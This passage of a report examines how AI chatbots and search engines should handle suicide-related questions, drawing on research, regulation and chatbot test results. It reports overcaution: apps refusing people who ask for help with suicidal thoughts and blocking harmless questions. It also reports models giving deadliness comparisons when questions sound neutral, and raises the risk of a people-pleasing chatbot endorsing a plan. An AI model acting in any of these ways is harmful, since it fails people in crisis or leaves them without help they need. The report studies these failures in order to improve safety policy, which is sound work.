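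Studies of this kind were unlikely to detect an effect of guidelines on deaths. Suppose one celebrity's death a year raises suicides by 13% for a month. Guidelines that removed the effect completely would lower the annual total by about 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, as is the effect of a small restriction on a physical method. The lack of a detected effect on deaths is therefore weak evidence against guidelines, though the improvement in reporting is not evidence that they save lives.

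### Young people who had searched for methods

Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *Online harms?*, examined inquests and other official investigations into the suicides of 544 people aged 10 to 19 in the United Kingdom between 2014 and 2016, which were 91% of all such deaths. Of the 544, 68 (13%) had searched online for information about methods, and 21 of those 68 (31%) died by a method they had searched for.

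Both percentages are probably too low. In more than two thirds of the 544 cases, the young person's devices had not been searched, their history had been deleted, or the records did not mention the internet. For 33 of the 68, investigators had recorded which method the person looked up, and 21 of those 33 (64%) died by a method they had searched for. Depending on what the other 35 looked up, the true figure for all 68 is between 31% and 82%.

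Even a figure of 82% would not show that searching caused any of these deaths. Someone may look up a method after they have already chosen it. About half of the 21 died by a method that was already common at their age, so some matches would occur by chance. The study also had no comparison group of living young people, and those who had searched were more likely to be isolated, to be ill and to have harmed themselves before. Rodway and colleagues say that the causal role is unclear. They suggest that regulating method information could prevent suicides, but the evidence they cite comes from medicine controls, pesticide withdrawals and barriers, so they assume the second link in the chain without testing it.

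### Search volume and deaths in the United States

*Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death*, by Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, compared monthly US search rates for the names of websites that promote or facilitate suicide with monthly suicide deaths between 2010 and 2021. The study divided deaths into three groups of methods, which are unnamed in the table, and used two kinds of statistical model. The percentages are the largest associations in the main model, compared with a month of no searches.

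| Deaths | Main model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 10–24, all methods | No association | Rise in the same month |
| Ages 10–24, two method groups | Rises of 79% and 55% | Clear rise for one group only |
| Ages 10–24, third method group | Fall of 33% three months later | Rise in the same month |
| Ages 25–64, all methods | Rise of 10% a month later | No association |
| Ages 25–64, two method groups | Rises of 50% and 44% | No association |
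| Ages 25–64, third method group | No association | No association |

In the second model, most of the associations among the young also turned negative two or three months later.

The results for adults were not robust, although the abstract describes the results that way. The main model adjusted for season and population size but not for long-term trends, and US suicide rates were higher in 2021 than in 2010. Two series that trend over the same years can appear linked even if they are unrelated. When the second model filtered out these trends before comparing the series, every adult association disappeared.

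In the main model, young people's deaths rose in two method groups and fell in the third, with no clear change in the total. We would expect this pattern if the sites influenced young people mostly by changing which method they used. We also cannot tell from national data whether anyone who searched for a site later died.

Kelsall and colleagues give one argument that method searches are more than a symptom of widespread distress. When they repeated the main analysis with general searches about suicide, most of the clear associations were with fewer deaths, not more. If searches rose whenever more people were suicidal, both kinds should have risen along with deaths. The argument has some force, but it relies on the same model that failed to hold up for adults.

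The researchers removed four peaks in searches, caused partly by news coverage and new laws, before analysing the data. Those peaks would have been a better test because searches rose for reasons that had little to do with how many people were already suicidal, which made them the closest thing to an experiment. *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024) did examine a rise of this kind, after a 2021 news story named one such site. Searches for the site were 842% higher than expected that week and stayed about 90% higher for the next six months. Some of the people searching were surely curious readers or worried parents. The study did not look at deaths, so it shows that naming a site sends people to look for it, but not what happens to them afterwards.

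### How search engines respond

Search engines have faced a similar problem for longer than chatbots have, and they usually leave the results mostly in place and put a crisis line on top. In March 2021, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues tested how well this worked for *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*. They ran ten queries in both English and Spanish on three search engines and judged the first 20 results of each search, 1,200 links in all. They counted a link as harmful if the page encouraged or facilitated suicide or discussed ways of doing it.

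The share of harmful links ranged from 7% on the best engine to 22% on the worst. The crisis line appeared for 55% of queries on one engine, 35% on another and 10% on the third. It appeared for 53% of English queries but only 13% of Spanish ones. Queries about a particular method, which may signal more danger than general ones, brought up the crisis line less often. On two engines, their share of harmful results was also about 20 percentage points higher. A query that expressed hopelessness without mentioning suicide did not trigger a crisis line on any engine in either language, which suggests that the engines were matching keywords.

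A larger audit found no improvement, though it used a different measure. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, announced in January 2024 that researchers had examined more than 37,000 links from five search engines. It found that 22% of the links led in a single click to content that celebrated or gave instructions for self-injury, suicide or eating disorders. DT Next reported that the figure was 19% even among the very top links. The researchers' searches included coded terms that communities use to hide their meaning, so an ordinary user would probably see less of this content.

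Search ranking strongly affects which pages people visit. Wong, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Accessing Suicide-Related Information on the Internet*, analysed a log of about 21 million searches from 2006. In suicide-related searches, 78% of clicks went to the first page of results and under 3% to the sixth page or beyond. Of the pages people reached, 11% gave details of methods. Far more were entertainment, research or support services, so a filter that treated every mention of suicide as dangerous would have been wrong most of the time.

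These audits are old, and search engines have since begun to place AI-written answers above their links. Search companies have to make the same decisions about those answers as chatbot developers do about theirs.

### What the law does

In the United Kingdom, intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime, and the Online Safety Act 2023 makes online services responsible for content that amounts to this offence. The Act applies to search engines and to user-to-user services, where people post material that others can see. Since March 2025, user-to-user services have had to take proportionate steps to stop people encountering such content and to remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to order other businesses to block a service.

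Ofcom's first investigation into a suicide forum shows how slowly restricting information can work, even in an extreme case. The regulator has linked the forum to more than 130 UK deaths (Antoniou, *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement*, 2026). It opened the case in April 2025, and the forum blocked UK visitors that July (Ofcom, *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum*, 2025). In November the charity Samaritans found that people in the UK could still reach the forum at a second address. Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 in May 2026 because registered UK users could still get in. By July it had concluded that it could take the case no further because the forum now blocked most UK users (Bennett, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*, 2026). Ofcom had earlier said that the restrictions made people less likely to encounter the content, but it gave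 no estimate of lives saved.

Evidence on the wider effect of the Act comes mainly from campaigners. Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reports that 34% of people aged 13 to 17 had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the previous week. An earlier report by Molly Rose Foundation (2025) put the figure at 43% for those with special educational needs or disabilities and 35% for the rest, so the overall figure has improved slightly at most. Both reports rely on what teenagers remember seeing, much of it on social media, and neither isolates information about methods or measures suicides. Smith's *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, reports critics' complaints that the Act causes services to remove too much and discourages small, low-risk forums. A chatbot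 policy can similarly restrict too much by refusing too often.

Australia acted earlier, making it illegal to promote suicide on the internet, according to Wong and colleagues, who also note that Japan and South Korea had blocked particular sites. Kelsall and colleagues report that Australia, Italy and Germany later blocked or restricted the original address of one well-known pro-suicide site. Neither study gives evidence of how these measures affected suicide rates. A country that blocked a site on a known date would be a good place to look for an effect, as researchers did with pesticide bans.

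### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

The argument also depends on a third claim, that a chatbot's reply adds something other sources don't. The audits tested only search engines, so the comparison with chatbots is an inference from how the two kinds of system work.

Someone who uses a search engine to learn about a method has to find the relevant pages, decide which ones to believe, put the pieces together and work out what applies to them. A chatbot can do all of this in one reply and then answer the next question. Even if none of the facts are new, the chatbot removes this work, along with the time it takes and the chances to give up.

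A page of search results also contains things the person did not ask for. In the 2006 log, about half of the clicks after the most general search about suicide went to community support pages, and only 9% went to pages with details of methods. People who searched directly for methods mostly reached pages that described them. A chatbot gives one reply instead of 20 links, so whether the person also sees a reason to wait depends on that reply.

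Encouragement adds a different risk from information, and perhaps a greater one. Forum members can agree with a reader and become more sympathetic to a plan over several weeks. A chatbot that has learned to please its users can do the same, but a reference page can't. Kelsall and colleagues found a contrast between general searches and searches for pro-suicide sites. This fits the idea that company and approval matter as well as facts, although their data cannot separate the two influences. If that idea is right, it makes sense to compare a long, agreeable chatbot conversation with a forum.

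### The objection that the information is available elsewhere

The strongest argument against withholding method information is that it achieves nothing. In the Ofcom audit, more than a fifth of links led to harmful content, and the forum case shows how hard it is to close even one source. On this view, someone determined to find the information will do so within minutes, while the pharmacology student and the bereaved mother go without an answer, so a refusal protects only the company.

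The usual reply is that bridge barriers and smaller painkiller packs have saved lives by adding delay and effort, even though an alternative was often easy to reach. Most people who search online never look past the first page of results, which suggests that small amounts of effort put people off there too.

The reply is reasonable, but it may not apply to the people who ask about methods. The case for delay is strongest for people whose crisis lasts minutes or hours, and they may be the least likely to research methods because they tend to use what is at hand. People who do research methods are more likely to be planning, and they can search again the next day. Delay may still help a planner whose intention comes and goes, but we can't assume that the benefit measured at bridges extends to people who look up methods.

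Even if most people could find the same facts elsewhere, refusing would still protect a few people, and it would barely inconvenience the student, who could find the facts elsewhere too. Suppose that 1,000 people in danger ask a chatbot for method information and 950 of them would find it anyway. Refusing then keeps it from the other 50, and that is the *N* in the formula for deaths averted. More than a million ChatGPT users a week may show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small share could be a large number of people. Nobody knows how many of them ask for method information, or how many would stop looking if a chatbot declined.

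Where the other 950 go also matters. Restricting a less deadly method can increase deaths if people turn to a deadlier one, and restricting information can have a similar effect. If a chatbot turns someone away coldly and they end up on a forum that gives the same facts and encourages suicide, they may be worse off than if they had stayed in the conversation. A response policy can affect how likely the person is to leave, though it can't control what is on the forum.

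### Where the analogy with physical means breaks down

Restricting a physical item works whether or not a person knows about it. Smaller packs probably help partly because people have less at home when a crisis comes. Withholding information doesn't change what they have at home, and nearly everyone already knows of the most common methods. Restricting information should therefore do the most good for details that few people know. The Hong Kong case also gives the clearest evidence that publicity changed behaviour for details of this kind.

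Knowledge is also harder to take back. A bridge barrier is still in place the tenth time someone approaches it, but if a chatbot declines nine times and answers the tenth, the person can keep the information, copy it or pass it on. Means restriction studies have no close equivalent to this, because they estimate the average effect of a restriction that stays in place, whereas a chatbot's protection depends on how it responds across many attempts.

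The largest difference between a chatbot and a barrier is in the chatbot's favour, because it can talk to people. Stories of people who came through a suicidal crisis may reduce suicidal thoughts, which researchers call the Papageno effect. A policy that treated the whole subject as dangerous would lose that benefit. In 2021, no search engine showed a crisis line for the message of hopelessness in the audit by Borge and colleagues, because the message lacked the expected words. A chatbot that understands ordinary language could recognise the hopelessness and ask the person how they are.

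## Deciding what to answer, answer in part or withhold

Most questions about suicide can be answered without helping anyone carry it out. A content policy has to let those through and catch the few that can't, and it can't sort them by subject because they all share one. It works better to estimate how far an answer would help a person in danger choose, obtain or carry out a method, and how much the same answer would help everyone else who asks. A national count of deaths is useful to a student and no help to someone who wants to act, whereas advice on hiding a plan from one's family would help that person a good deal and be of no use to the student.

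For each kind of question, a policy writer can work through four steps:

1. Write out what a full answer would contain, and mark every part that counts as method information.
2. List the other people who ask this question and what they need from the answer.
3. If nothing is marked, answer. If the other askers would still get something useful without the marked parts, give a partial answer. If they wouldn't, withhold.
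4. Decide which signs of danger should make the reply more cautious than the default.

The table applies these steps to eleven kinds of question, each from an adult whose conversation shows no sign of danger. No study has tested the defaults as a set.

| Kind of question | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Answer | Counts by year, age or region don't help anyone act, and students, journalists and health planners need them |
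| Prevention and policy | Answer | A pesticide ban or a bridge barrier makes sense without any detail about the method |
| Bereavement | Answer | Relatives are trying to understand a death that has already happened, and they usually know the method |
| First aid after self-harm | Answer at once | The injury exists already, and delay can make it worse |
| Assisted-dying law | Answer on the law, withhold drugs and procedures | Eligibility rules are public, while the procedure is method information |
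| Medicine safety | Partial answer | Label limits and warning symptoms protect people, while the amount that would kill helps hardly anyone else |
| Fiction | Partial answer | A story needs the character's feelings and the aftermath, and a working method stays usable inside a story |
| Research | Partial answer | Study designs and effect sizes are harmless, and a chatbot can't check who is a researcher |
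| Comparisons between methods | Withhold | A ranking by deadliness helps someone choose |
| Obtaining means | Answer for everyday items, explain only the legal steps for regulated ones | Nearly everyone who asks about an everyday item wants it for its ordinary use |
| Concealment | Withhold | Secrecy removes the people who might step in |

### Where the lines are hard to draw

Some statistics on suicide methods effectively compare how lethal they are. The share of deaths that involve a broad class of method describes a population, and governments use it to decide what to restrict. But case fatality rates for named methods show which one is most likely to kill, so a chatbot should withhold them even if the question sounds academic. A student can learn what case fatality means from an example with unnamed methods and invented figures.

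The legal steps for getting a regulated item are often a form of means restriction. A waiting period delays access for someone in crisis, and a prescription requirement puts another person between them and the item. A chatbot can therefore explain these steps, but it should not help anyone get round them or find the quickest route.

A chatbot can't verify that someone is writing fiction or doing research, so a useful test for any exception is what a person would gain by lying to get it. If the chatbot helps novelists with a character's state of mind and the family's shock, someone pretending to be a novelist gets the same help but no method information. An exception that allows the chatbot to describe a working method would also give that method to anyone who lied. An app can also add support without changing the story. According to Anthropic, the classifier that triggers the help banner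 on Claude.ai also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm.

Researchers and content moderators often paste in text that already contains method information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, allows a model to translate, summarise or classify sensitive text supplied by the user, because OpenAI reasons that the user already has the content and the added risk is small. The model must not add to the text or refine dangerous details. This exception relaxes only the rules on restricted and sensitive content. The rule against enabling self-harm is elsewhere in the document, so it's unclear how far the exception applies here. Labelling a forum post for a moderator seems safe, since the output is only a label, but correcting or completing a pasted plan is unsafe whoever asks.

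Response policies need to define concealment narrowly. A chatbot can help someone choose clothes or make-up to cover old scars at a wedding. But helping someone hide a fresh injury or a current suicide plan from the people around them makes rescue less likely. A person may also have good reason not to tell a particular relative, in which case a useful reply helps them work out who else they could tell.

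### How chatbots' answers compare with clinicians' ratings

In a study led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation, 13 mental health clinicians scored 30 suicide-related questions from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers grouped the questions into five risk levels by average score, then put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, which gave 9,000 replies. Petrova (2025) describes the results, which date from late 2024, in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

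No chatbot directly answered a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions, while Gemini answered them only 25% of the time. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, reused the 30 questions in March 2026. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama, each by two routes. One was the ordinary consumer app. The other was the API, the programming interface through which developers build their own products on a model. With 100 repeats of every question by each route, they collected 30,000 replies. Overall, 77.4% of the API replies were direct answers, compared with 62.2% in the apps. The rates by level, worked out from their results for each question,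 were:

| Clinicians' rating | Questions | Direct answers, API | Direct answers, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Low | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Medium | 10 | 87% | 71% |
| High | 5 | 80% | 48% |
| Very high | 6 | 25% | 5% |

The models mostly confused high-risk questions with medium-risk ones, and through the API they barely distinguished the two. Four of the five high-risk questions asked for comparisons of deadliness. Clinicians gave them all the same risk level, yet the apps answered one 90% of the time and another 20%.

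Three of the very-high-risk questions asked outright how to carry out a fatal attempt, and the models gave direct answers in 3 of 3,000 replies. The other three asked, in neutral factual terms, for physical details that affect how deadly an attempt would be. The API answered these about half the time and the apps 9% of the time. Clinicians saw the same danger in both sets, so the models seem to have responded more to the wording than to what the answer would contain. The first of the four steps is meant to prevent this mistake by considering the answer before the question's tone.

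Gemini also changed between the two studies. By 2026 its app answered nearly every very-low-risk question, so it no longer over-refused questions about statistics. But it also answered 85% of the high-risk questions, up from 20%, while ChatGPT's app dropped from 78% to 41%. Part of these shifts may come from the sorting of replies, which people did in the first study and a language model did in the second. That is unlikely to explain changes this large, since the language model agreed with human raters on 96.3% of a sample of 300 replies, though agreement was lowest, at 90%, for the high-risk questions.

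In one extreme case, Claude directly answered 48% of the very-high-risk questions through the API and none in its app. In Anthropic's own test, a slightly earlier Claude model, also without its system prompt, replied appropriately to 98.7% of clearly risky requests. These results seem inconsistent, most likely because the tests used different kinds of questions. Anthropic's example of clear risk is a user in crisis asking for details of methods, and Claude refused every outright request in the Cantor study too. Anthropic's score is probably a poor guide to how Claude handles dangerous questions that sound academic.

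A direct answer isn't always a bad one. In one question, a person in despair asked whether suicide can ever be justified, and a thoughtful "no" would count as a direct answer. Cantor and colleagues did not rate how harmful each reply was, but they did count referrals to crisis services, and about a third of the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions included none. Every test was a single English message, and all five companies have had time to change their products since.

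These risk levels cannot be used as a content policy on their own, because the clinicians scored the danger of answering but not the benefit. The medium level includes both requests for advice from people with suicidal thoughts and questions about obtaining regulated items, so a policy of withholding everything rated medium or higher would turn away the people it most needs to reach. The 30 questions do not cover bereavement, fiction, first aid after self-harm, assisted-dying law or concealment, so the defaults for those topics are based only on argument.

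### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

All three companies forbid instructions for suicide, but their rules differ in whom they bind and what exceptions they allow.

Under OpenAI's rule for its model, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and neither users nor developers can override this root-level rule. The model should take the same protective approach when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. In one OpenAI example, a user reports losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item. The model is meant to withhold the answer and address the person's safety. The Cantor study included a similar shopping question with no such background, and every model answered it every time.

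Other guidance in the same document says that in mental health conversations the model should never change the subject or quit. OpenAI places this guidance at user level, so a developer can override it. The guidance conflicts with the automatic cut-off that Kristie Carrier's lawsuit asks a court to impose. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that the model should refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously to the rest.

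Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from using Claude to promote, facilitate or glamorise suicide or self-harm, for example by soliciting methods, instructions, or ways of hiding these behaviours from others. On a literal reading, a person in crisis who asks about methods has broken the rules, and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend users who break them. Its guidance for the model instead calls for care and referral to human support. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating explicitly that nobody will lose their account for asking about methods while in distress.

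The policy also covers developers who use the API. If their product assesses, diagnoses or treats a mental health condition, a qualified person must review its recommendations before they reach anyone. This requirement helps with clinical apps but doesn't cover a game or homework tool in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts.

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* say that Gemini should not produce instructions for suicide or self-harm, and its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from generating content that facilitates self-harm. Google's rules are the most open to exceptions. The guidelines take educational, documentary, artistic and scientific purposes into account, and the use policy allows exceptions for the same purposes or where substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. Neither document says whether an artistic or scientific purpose could ever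 justify instructions for suicide, which an auditor would most want to know.

The companies also disagree about asking users for their reasons. In its rule on illicit behaviour, OpenAI says the model should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to comply. Anthropic gives credit for clarifying questions in its tests of longer conversations. The two approaches are compatible if the model asks to find out how the person is, and the answer doesn't get them information the model would otherwise withhold.

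None of the three companies publishes a list like the table of defaults, with a rule for each kind of question, so outsiders have to infer from tests how the companies treat comparisons or fiction.

### Three positions on method information

One position is to withhold method detail from everyone. The best argument for it is that a chatbot cannot tell who is asking and cannot take information back once it is given. If the answer depends on the user's story, people in danger have a reason to invent one. Under a universal rule, a refusal also implies no judgement about the user, because a bereaved mother gets the same reply as anyone else. The rule is easy to audit, since a tester only needs to check whether the detail appeared. People with a legitimate need lose less than it seems, because a toxicologist, for example, has professional references that are more reliable than a chatbot.

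The weakness of a rule against giving instructions is in how it defines detail. In the Cantor study, models with a firm rule of this kind still gave out dangerous facts when the question sounded neutral. A rule strict enough to block all such facts would also block safety advice and prevention research.

Those who would let context decide argue that the same words can mean different things. A universal rule doesn't cover the household item in OpenAI's example, because its location becomes method information only because of the user's situation. Context also lets a chatbot answer more fully for the large majority of users who are in no danger. But context can be missing or false. A single message provides almost none, and people who have decided to act may say nothing that reveals their intent.

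These problems suggest using context only to make replies more cautious. People rarely fake distress to get a more cautious reply, but anyone can claim to be a nurse. Earlier messages should therefore be able to make a reply more careful, but claims about profession or purpose should not unlock information about suicide methods. OpenAI's 2026 changes mainly make replies more cautious, whereas Google's exceptions allow purpose to loosen a rule.

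The third position puts adults' autonomy and access to information first. Libraries don't ask readers for their reasons, and a company that decides which lawful facts an adult may have exercises a good deal of power over people it can't see. Most people who ask are in no danger, but every restriction burdens them. Suspicion may also do harm, because someone who expects alarm will say less. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives that worry some support. The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* partly reflects this position. It aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe, and to avoid paternalism by letting users and developers change most defaults.

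The autonomy argument is weaker for instructions, though, because autonomy matters most when a choice is settled, and evidence shows that many suicidal crises are short and full of doubt. Withholding a method for an evening preserves a person's chance to reconsider, which death would end. A chatbot also can't confirm that it is talking to an adult. OpenAI names self-harm instructions as a case where empowering the user conflicts with preventing harm, and it lets no one change its rule against providing them.

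The autonomy argument is much stronger for questions about law, ethics and policy. Adults are entitled to read and argue about assisted-dying legislation. OpenAI tells its models to respond to questions about whether euthanasia should be legal by setting out the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. That seems right for a general question, but a user who asks about eligibility while describing hopelessness also needs a reply to the hopelessness.

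Most of the defaults hold under any of the three positions, which differ mainly on comparisons, regulated items, and detail in fiction and research. The case for a universal rule is stronger on these, because few people need the detail from a chatbot and one wrong answer can cause permanent harm. Context matters more for the everyday questions that a universal rule would always answer.

### What over-refusal costs

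Needless refusals leave little evidence. The families suing OpenAI complain about what ChatGPT wrote or failed to flag, not about harmless answers it withheld, so legal pressure pushes companies to refuse more.

People seeking help have the most to lose when a chatbot withholds an answer. Two of the 30 questions asked for advice about suicidal thoughts. In 200 attempts, Grok's app never gave a direct answer to either, though the same model answered all 200 through the API. Some of the app's replies may have included a crisis line, since the researchers classed a bare referral as indirect. But a person who asks what to do and gets only a refusal and a phone number has been turned away, and Cantor and colleagues note that refusing to engage can itself do harm. In the 2024 tests, ChatGPT often declined to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and when it referred people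 to a hotline, it gave an older number instead of 988.

Carers fare better when they ask a general question. All five models, by both routes, answered every time when a worried friend asked how to help. A harder case is a parent who has been told to make the home safer and needs to know which medicines and other items to lock away or hand to a relative. Lethal means safety counselling consists largely of such advice, and it has to mention the items. A filter that blocks any message combining suicide with a medicine would withhold the advice parents need to restrict access to means.

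The defaults leave clinicians without some information they may need. A doctor choosing a medicine for a patient who has overdosed before may need to know which options are safest in overdose, which means comparing how deadly they are. Professional references can supply that comparison, but a separate service for verified clinicians might be better. Anthropic already offers adjusted safeguards to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its policy mentions no equivalent for people who treat suicidal patients.

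Published refusal rates are limited evidence that chatbots rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests related to suicide and self-harm, about 3 in every 4,000. Its examples of benign requests are on plainly harmless topics, such as prevention research. Most over-refusal is likely to occur with ambiguous messages, such as fiction and indirect expressions of distress. The same tests included these messages, but Anthropic did not report a separate score for them.

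### One question in three contexts

The pharmacology student, the bereaved mother and the person in danger all wanted to know what an overdose of a common medicine does to the body.

When there are no earlier messages, the chatbot answers in part. It explains in general terms which organs an overdose damages and why, warns against exceeding the limit on the label, and describes when to get urgent help. It leaves out the lethal amount and any comparison with other medicines, which a student doesn't need for an assignment. It can also ask whether someone has taken too much, since the user may be a worried parent. The chatbot uses the reply to judge how urgent the situation is, but withholds the same details whatever the reply.

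**The user says her son has died and she is reading the coroner's report.** The purpose changes much more than the content. The chatbot acknowledges her loss and explains the report's terms and findings. This adds almost no method information because she already has the facts. If she asks whether a smaller amount would have been survivable, the chatbot should not give a figure. It can say that many bereaved parents ask this and that the coroner or family doctor can talk it through with her. Someone who made up this story would learn nothing usable from these answers.

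**The user wrote earlier about wanting to die.** The wording is the same, but the default no longer applies. The chatbot withholds the explanation and asks whether the user has taken anything and whether they are safe now. If they have taken something, emergency help comes first. If they haven't, it offers a crisis line, suggests asking someone to look after the medicines for a while, and stays in the conversation. It tells the user that it won't explain the medicine's effects, and why.

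All three replies should include the warning that a person who has taken too much of a medicine can feel well at first and still need treatment immediately. This information doesn't help anyone carry out an attempt, and it could save the life of the person a refusal was meant to protect.

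## What clinicians know about warning signs

The defaults for each kind of question apply when nothing in the conversation suggests danger. Policy writers need some idea of what danger looks like to decide when to depart from those defaults, and most of the evidence comes from clinical research. Clinicians distinguish risk factors, such as a past attempt, which raise someone's risk over years, from warning signs, which suggest danger within hours or days.

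### The signs that experts agreed on

Rudd, Berman and colleagues (2006), in *Warning signs for suicide*, set out the list that a panel of experts had agreed on for the American Association of Suicidology, a US prevention organisation. Three signs call for the most urgent response:

- threatening suicide or self-harm
- looking for a way to do it
- talking or writing about death, dying or suicide

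The other warning signs are hopelessness, rage, recklessness, feeling trapped, drinking or using drugs more, withdrawing from other people, anxiety or disturbed sleep, dramatic mood changes, and seeing no reason to live.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a suicide method because they want to use it is showing one of the most urgent warning signs. If the chatbot only declines the request, it leaves that sign unaddressed.

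The panel had little evidence, so it relied on clinical experience, case reports, investigations after deaths and studies of the year before a suicide, and it called its list preliminary. Better research has been slow to appear, probably because the signs are sometimes brief and hard to measure, as *Examining contemporaneous and temporal associations of real-time suicidal ideation using network analysis* suggests.

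### How well risk factors predict

Researchers have studied risk factors far more than warning signs. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2016), a meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, pooled 365 studies from a 50-year period that tried to predict suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and did not improve over that period.

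This is compatible with the very high risk that follows an attempt, because a factor can multiply a small risk many times and most people who have it will still not die by suicide. The average study in the meta-analysis also lasted nearly ten years, and few studies tested several factors together, so the results are little help in judging who is in danger tonight.

Franklin and colleagues hoped that machine learning would do better by combining many factors. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Only 6% to 17% of the people whom the algorithms rated as high risk later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. This was no better than the older questionnaires. They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding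 who gets treatment, and that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm should have their needs assessed and receive aftercare.

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. Of the 167 models it reviewed, only 14 had been tested on people outside the original data, and nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias. But five models performed well in outside tests. The median score in those tests was 0.81. This means that if you picked one person who later harmed themselves and one who didn't, the model would give the first a higher risk score about 81% of the time.

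The reviews disagree mainly about how to use risk predictions, and less about how accurate they are. Because suicide is rare, a model can rank people's risk well even though most of those near the top never harm themselves. Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that mental health services must set priorities because their resources are limited, and that they currently do so using clinicians' judgement alone. A chatbot company doesn't have to ration concern in the same way. Asking a user how they are has little downside, although a bereaved mother may resent the question. It therefore makes more sense to use the warning signs to decide when to ask than to sort users into safe and unsafe.

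### The hours before an attempt

Researchers can find out what changes just before a suicide attempt by comparing people with themselves. In *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*, Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 349 adults in five US hospitals, on average less than four days after an attempt. They asked about the six hours before the attempt and the same six hours on the previous day. A person's age, diagnosis and history are the same on both days, so they can't explain any difference. The table shows the nine signs that still distinguished the two days when the researchers analysed all the signs together.

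| Sign | Six hours before the attempt | Same hours the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talked or wrote about death or suicide | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| Prepared their affairs for after their death | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Drank alcohol | 24.6% | 11.5% |
| Had an upsetting event with someone, such as a break-up | 39.0% | 14.9% |
| Felt scared (0 to 5) | 3.17 | 1.80 |
| Felt hostile (0 to 5) | 3.08 | 1.78 |
| Felt empty (0 to 5) | 4.20 | 3.45 |
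| Felt like a burden (0 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.04 |
| Saw no reason to live (0 to 5) | 4.23 | 3.23 |

Hopelessness also rose, from 3.47 to 4.19, but it added no further information once the analysis included feeling like a burden and seeing no reason to live. There was no clear difference in trouble with work, money or the law, though few patients reported such trouble.

At the best cut-off, the nine signs identified 69% of the periods before an attempt and wrongly flagged 23% of the earlier periods. They would probably do worse on new patients, because the model was built and tested on the same interviews. The patients were also explaining an attempt they had just made, which may have affected their memory of the day. All of them survived, so the signs may differ in people who die.

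Even so, the study gives reason not to rely on explicit statements. In the six hours before the attempt, 73% of the patients did not talk or write about death or suicide.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the main reason people gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others. This is often ordinary tact, and it is very different from the belief Bagge's patients rated, that their family would be happier without them. But the two can sound alike in a message, so a follow-up question is worthwhile when a user says they came to the chatbot to avoid being a burden.

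Warning signs look much more dependable when researchers work backwards from deaths. *Age-specific profiles of suicide warning signs among Korean suicide decedents, 2013–2020* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) found at least one recorded sign in 92.9% of 96,501 suicides. Trained coders took the signs from police reports based on suicide notes and the memories of relatives, colleagues and friends. But the signs include low mood, anxiety and complaints of physical discomfort, which are common in people in no danger, and the study had no comparison group of living people.

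Warning signs differed by age. Complaints of physical discomfort were far more typical of people aged 65 and over, while anxiety and unusually elevated mood were more typical of the young. Developers who build a detector around how young people express despair could miss an older man who writes mostly about his pain.

### People who say no

McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation when assessed earlier. The figure was 78% in settings outside psychiatry, such as primary care. Most chatbot users are probably more like primary care patients than psychiatric patients. Only 1.7% of people who did express suicidal ideation died by suicide over an average of nine years.

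Some of these people may never have been asked about suicidal thoughts, so they didn't necessarily deny having them, and the assessment could have been years before the death. *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, a review of 22 papers, comes closer to showing what people say at their last contact. About half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the previous week or month, as had about 30% of those who attempted it. In interviews, about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied having them.

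Some people hide suicidal thoughts out of shame or because they don't want to be stopped, as a member of McHugh's team explains in *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide* (Cambridge University Press). Others may be telling the truth when they deny having such thoughts. Suicidal feelings can change quickly, so a person who has none on Monday can be in crisis on Thursday.

### How fast suicidal thoughts change

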